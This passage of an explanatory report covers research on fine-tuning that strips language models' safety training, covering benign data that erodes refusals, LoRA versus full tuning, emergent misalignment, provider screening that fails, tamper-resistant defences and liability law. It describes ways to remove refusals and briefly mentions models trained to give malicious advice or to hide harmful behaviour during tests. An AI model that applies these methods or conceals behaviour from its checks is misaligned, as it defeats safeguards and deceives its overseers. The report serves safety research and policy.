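where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which runs from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are those that the original and fine-tuned models give to the wanted token. The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. The constant βₜ sets how quickly. It was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token is ten times as likely as before, the weight is about 2% with β = 2 but still 89% with β = 0.1.

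With this restriction, 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Training on conversation summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model still summarized almost as well. This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect nearly disappeared. But it comes from two models with about 7 billion parameters, and better safety training might affect more of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

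### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. To find them, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the same product of gradients as the method for scoring data during a single training run. Their score for a harmless example is

score = (gradient on the example · average gradient on harmful answers) − (gradient on the example · average gradient on refusals)

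The harmful answers and the refusals respond to the same ten harmful requests. A high score means training on the harmless example moves the model's parameters toward complying with such requests and away from refusing them.

After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 66.5% of test requests. The figure was 13.0% with 100 random examples and 3.8% with the 100 lowest-scoring ones. The second half of the formula, which uses the refusals, was essential. When the researchers ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the least similar examples did slightly more damage than the most similar.

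Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems. He and colleagues therefore rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, and this change of format alone raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The result fits the idea that the opening tokens matter most, since a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

The subject matter of the training data is a less reliable guide. Fine-tuning on 100 random school maths problems gave a rate of 41.0% in a study by He and colleagues. Qi, Panda and colleagues got 3.3% with the same model and problems from the same collection, but they used different training settings and test requests.

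Guo and colleagues dispute that gradients are the main cause. They ranked Alpaca examples by similarity to harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the 100 least similar. The model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. As they describe it, however, the first ranking left out the comparison with refusals, and He and colleagues had already found that rankings without that comparison work badly. So avoiding the worst examples helps, but it did not come close to preserving this model's refusals.

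### A few safety-critical components

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University propose that safety training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no decision, at the start of its answer, about whether to comply. They identified a small set of neurons critical to that decision, according to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*. When they froze these neurons during fine-tuning, the model kept the original's safety characteristics while adapting to its new task.

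If the decision depends on a few neurons, small changes could undo it while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact, as happened in the experiments. The freezing result also suggests that new tasks don't usually need those neurons, so the damage is an avoidable side effect.

The location of the critical parts is less clear. Guo and colleagues place them near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small parameter changes in part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. They also copied the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. The copying result proves little, because the model does almost no further processing between the final layer and the choice of word. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues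 (2026) note that other studies point to early or middle layers, and that the signal may be spread across the whole network.

### Do newer models lose their safety training too?

Differences in how researchers trained the models explain the apparent contradictions between tests from 2026. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, a cheaper and very common method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on Alpaca.

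| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA prevented the loss of safety on small datasets, but on Llama-3.1 much of that protection was gone once the dataset reached 5,000 examples. This agrees with the 2023 paper, in which LoRA training on the full Alpaca dataset raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate to 25.2%.

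Fine-tuning can also leave a model's safety behaviour almost unchanged. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on a cleaned version of Alpaca, usually with 1,000 examples. The models' average harm scores on AdvBench were then between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. In a separate run with LoRA and 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

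Zhang and colleagues dispute an earlier study's conclusion that developers who fine-tune for one narrow task, as they often do, are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. They trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. On most tasks, the higher rate reduced the safety of all three models substantially more than the lower rate did. It also usually gave better results on the task itself, so a developer who looks only at task performance has a reason to choose the more damaging rate. Mistral, which started with the weakest safety training, became much less safe even at the lower rate.

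The problem also occurs in models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three of them. Training them on harmless recordings, selected for their closeness to harmful ones, raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

The text models in these tests have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the largest models are as fragile. For small open-weight models, the evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can still remove most refusals, but whether it does depends heavily on the method, the learning rate and the amount of data.

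### Lost refusals and new misbehaviour

Qi and colleagues describe what they observed as the removal of guardrails, and infer that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". On this view, a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers because it was always able to and no longer refuses. Llama-2 complied with most harmful requests before it had any safety training, which supports this view.

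Results from 2025 don't fit that account so easily. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence that misalignment can spread beyond the task in the training data. Losing refusals would only explain why a model complies with harmful requests, but these models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

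The 2023 experiments could not have detected unprompted misbehavior because all 330 test requests were harmful. A model that had only stopped refusing could have received the same score as one that had also begun to misbehave unprompted.

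## What does this mean for open-weight models and fine-tuning services?

In the 2023 experiments, removing the refusals of a closed model was about as cheap as removing those of an open-weight one. Three months later, Jia and her co-authors took that result to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for Stanford HAI. They argued that selling fine-tuning brings a closed model's risks close to those of an open one. Governments were considering limits on open releases at the time, partly for safety reasons, but such limits would not address the risks from closed models that customers can fine-tune.

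The brief first recommends that companies warn customers that safety training may not survive fine-tuning. A developer might customise a model for a school app, for example, without realising that the tuning also removed its safeguards. Henderson and colleagues also wanted companies to share their safety tools so that customers could restore the safeguards afterwards. Most companies kept these tools private, even when they released the model. Guo and colleagues later restored refusals with as few as ten safety examples, which suggests that such repairs can take little effort, at least for small models.

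The brief also called for legal protection for good-faith safety researchers, and for guidelines on what they should publish, since some had released detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. Its broadest recommendation was that policymakers focus more on how people use models downstream and less on whether a model is open or closed.

### Can a service keep a customer's model safe?

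A fine-tuning service keeps the model's parameters private and trains the model on data the customer uploads. The company running it can therefore intervene before, during and after training, and Qi and colleagues tested a remedy at each stage.

Screening the data caught little. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the 100 harmful instructions in the researchers' largest attack and 21% of the answers. Two other tools, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged 4% and 6% of the instructions. The screening that OpenAI applied to customers' uploads flagged none of the 100 examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst harm score, so a better filter was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool flagged the ten obedience examples, which contained nothing openly harmful.

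The second remedy was to mix safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the customer's data. The table shows GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate with the largest number of safety examples the team tried.

| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | After, nothing added | After, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
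| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

Mixing in safety examples helped in every case but never fully restored the model's original safety. Adding more examples didn't always help, since adding 500 to Alpaca gave 19.7%, slightly better than adding 1,000. Qi and colleagues expected the repair to be incomplete because the original safety training had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the added examples only gave the model refusals to imitate.

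A company can also test the model after tuning, but a customer can train harmful behaviour to stay hidden during the test.

### Choosing which safety examples to add

Badly chosen safety examples can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning tests with one safety example added for every 100 task examples. When they drew the safety examples at random from BeaverTails, a public dataset, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 59.2% of harmful requests, compared with 20.2% when they added no safety examples. They attribute the increase to noisy examples in the dataset.

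Their method, DataRx, looks for examples that teach refusals the model lacks. It leaves the customer's own data alone. For each harmful request in the safety dataset, DataRx compares the dataset's safe answer with the answer the model currently gives. It assigns each answer a refusal score by measuring how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles the average for 100 known refusals, then subtracting its resemblance to the average for 100 known harmful answers. The value of a safety example is then

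value = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

with both scores averaged over all the model's layers. If the model already refuses a request, the two scores are similar and the example has little to teach. If the model complies, the gap is large, and DataRx adds the example to the training data.

The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers with two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis.

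| Model | Nothing added | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

DataRx beat random selection throughout, and performance on the customers' tasks generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. But the choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the selection method. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better than examples DataRx selected from BeaverTails. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. All the task data were harmless, so the results apply to honest customers and don't show how well the method would work against a malicious one.

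Filtering the customer's data has looked less promising: Guo and colleagues' attempt still left Llama-3.1 far from safe.

### What the providers allow in late 2026

When the brief came out, six large companies offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and its remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't present the closure as a safety measure.

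Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, is moving more slowly. Under a schedule from June 2026, it lets existing customers train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers lose access when the base models retire, which was scheduled for October 2026. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists GPT-5, in private preview, and four open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

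Google Cloud lets customers tune its Gemini models on examples, on human preferences or by reinforcement learning. Its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lists several of its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as models customers can tune. Most of the closed models that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon let customers tune date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models now available.

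OpenAI has published the most detailed checks. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, such as threats, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. According to Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, Microsoft rejects a training job if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and it tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning doesn't discuss safety checks, so it is unclear which checks, if any, Google runs.

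Customers still don't always get the warning that Jia and her co-authors wanted. OpenAI tells them to run their own safety tests, but Microsoft tells them that ten examples, the minimum for a fine-tuning job, aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of teaching a model a new task, but ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals.

Later attacks have also got past basic screening of training data. An AI auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught 56.2% of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is a problem if attackers are rare. If one job in a thousand were harmful, the auditor would flag about 18 harmless jobs for every harmful one it caught.

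### What can protect a model after its release?

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it on their own computer or a rented one, without sending the data to the developer or submitting the tuned model for a test. Qi and colleagues suggested that licences could require a tuned model to pass safety checks before anyone releases it, but they acknowledged that this would be difficult to enforce against an adversary. Any dependable protection therefore has to be part of the original weights before the developer releases them.

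One approach is to simulate the attack during training. In a 2023 article for Stanford HAI, Henderson described "self-destructing models" that he had developed with other colleagues. The training procedure searches for parameters that work well for the intended task but give an attacker a poor starting point for a harmful one. In a small test, repurposing the model gave an attacker little advantage over starting from an untrained one.

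Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeatedly simulated fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the original model to make those attacks less successful, while training it to keep its ordinary abilities. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

It is unclear how long such safeguards last. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested defences of this kind and found that small changes to an attack could defeat them. Even shuffling the training data differently could affect the result. Because a developer can prepare for only some of the possible attacks, an attacker can keep trying new settings until one works.

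Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the pretraining data to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier defences had withstood. Their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. An attacker therefore has to teach the model the subject instead of just undoing its refusals.

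The protection weakens if a prompt or search tool supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could still use it. Filtering also works only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model needs no such knowledge to write a harassing message or a fraudulent email, and a developer couldn't remove all the relevant training data without damaging the model's general use of language.

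Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it wasn't a substantial advance on them.

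This is a more useful test than checking whether the released model refuses, since an attacker will remove the refusals anyway. But OpenAI judged its own model against its own risk threshold and covered only two kinds of harm. The result also reflects only what its researchers could achieve in 2025. Someone with better training methods or tools could make the same weights more capable of harm later, when it is too late to reconsider the release.

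### Do open and closed models carry equal risk?

Henderson and colleagues wrote in a brief that customers can fine-tune most closed models just like open ones, "resulting in the same risks". The evidence supports the narrower claim that in 2023 it was about equally easy to remove the refusals of one closed model and one open model, when the closed model's provider had weak checks. The original paper more cautiously said that fine-tuning services bring closed and open models closer together, but that closed models have more options for protection. The brief also accepted that closed models might prove easier to protect in future.

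Those options matter most after something goes wrong. If a service discovers a new attack, it can improve its checks for every later job. It can also monitor how people use a model. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI classifies the risk of requests to GPT-5 and later models, warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones, and cuts off access if they continue, usually after seven days. A service can also withdraw a model. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, but anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss, the model it compared with o3, can keep using it indefinitely. For two equally capable models, then, releasing the weights carries more risk than selling well-monitored access to fine-tuning.

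Models aren't equally capable, though, and removing refusals only exposes what a model can already do. An open-weight release adds little danger if people can already get the same help from another model or a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that policymakers should assess the marginal risk of a release, the risk beyond what existing technology creates. They found too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. A closed model with poor monitoring could easily be more dangerous than an open one if it is much more capable.

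Openness also has benefits that a service can't fully provide. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, whereas a service may have to inspect customers' data to carry out its safety checks. Users can keep a version that works instead of losing it when the provider retires the base model. Outside researchers can examine the parameters, which was necessary for BEEAR and for Guo and colleagues' study of fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models give people outside a few companies some of the power to decide what behaviour is acceptable.

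The brief was right that a rule based only on whether the weights are public would miss dangerous fine-tuning of closed models. But rules should still distinguish open models from closed ones, because a developer can't take back weights after releasing them. That is a reason to require worst-case testing before an open release and continuing checks on a fine-tuning service.

### Who is responsible when the safeguards disappear?

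Suppose a developer releases a model with good safeguards, a customer's fine-tuning removes them, and the resulting product harms someone. Qi and colleagues asked who would be liable and found no clear answer under the law at the time. Fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm, particularly if nobody could have used the original model for the harmful purpose. The customer might not have known that the safeguards were gone. Qi and colleagues recommended that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren invest as much in safety as the original developer did and not rely on the safeguards it inherited.

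The European Union has settled part of the question. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

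Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. Updating all the parameters takes roughly as much computation per token as pretraining, so to reach it a customer would need about a third as much text as the original developer used. The datasets that weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments were tiny by comparison. The threshold spares small businesses from rules meant for large developers, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Other parts of the Act can still apply to the product a customer builds, depending on its use.

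Researchers who look for these failures also take risks. To test GPT-3.5, Qi and colleagues had to upload the kind of data that a provider's rules are meant to keep out, and they reported the results to OpenAI before publishing. A provider that detects such work might suspend the researcher's account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Jia co-wrote, proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, and independent reviewers or a fair appeals process would decide who qualifies.

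Progress has been partial. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the legal ban on bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI testing, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that adopt it. OpenAI has a special access programme for some life-science research that needs a less restricted model, but the company says it currently can't unblock an individual user's identifier once its automated enforcement has blocked it.
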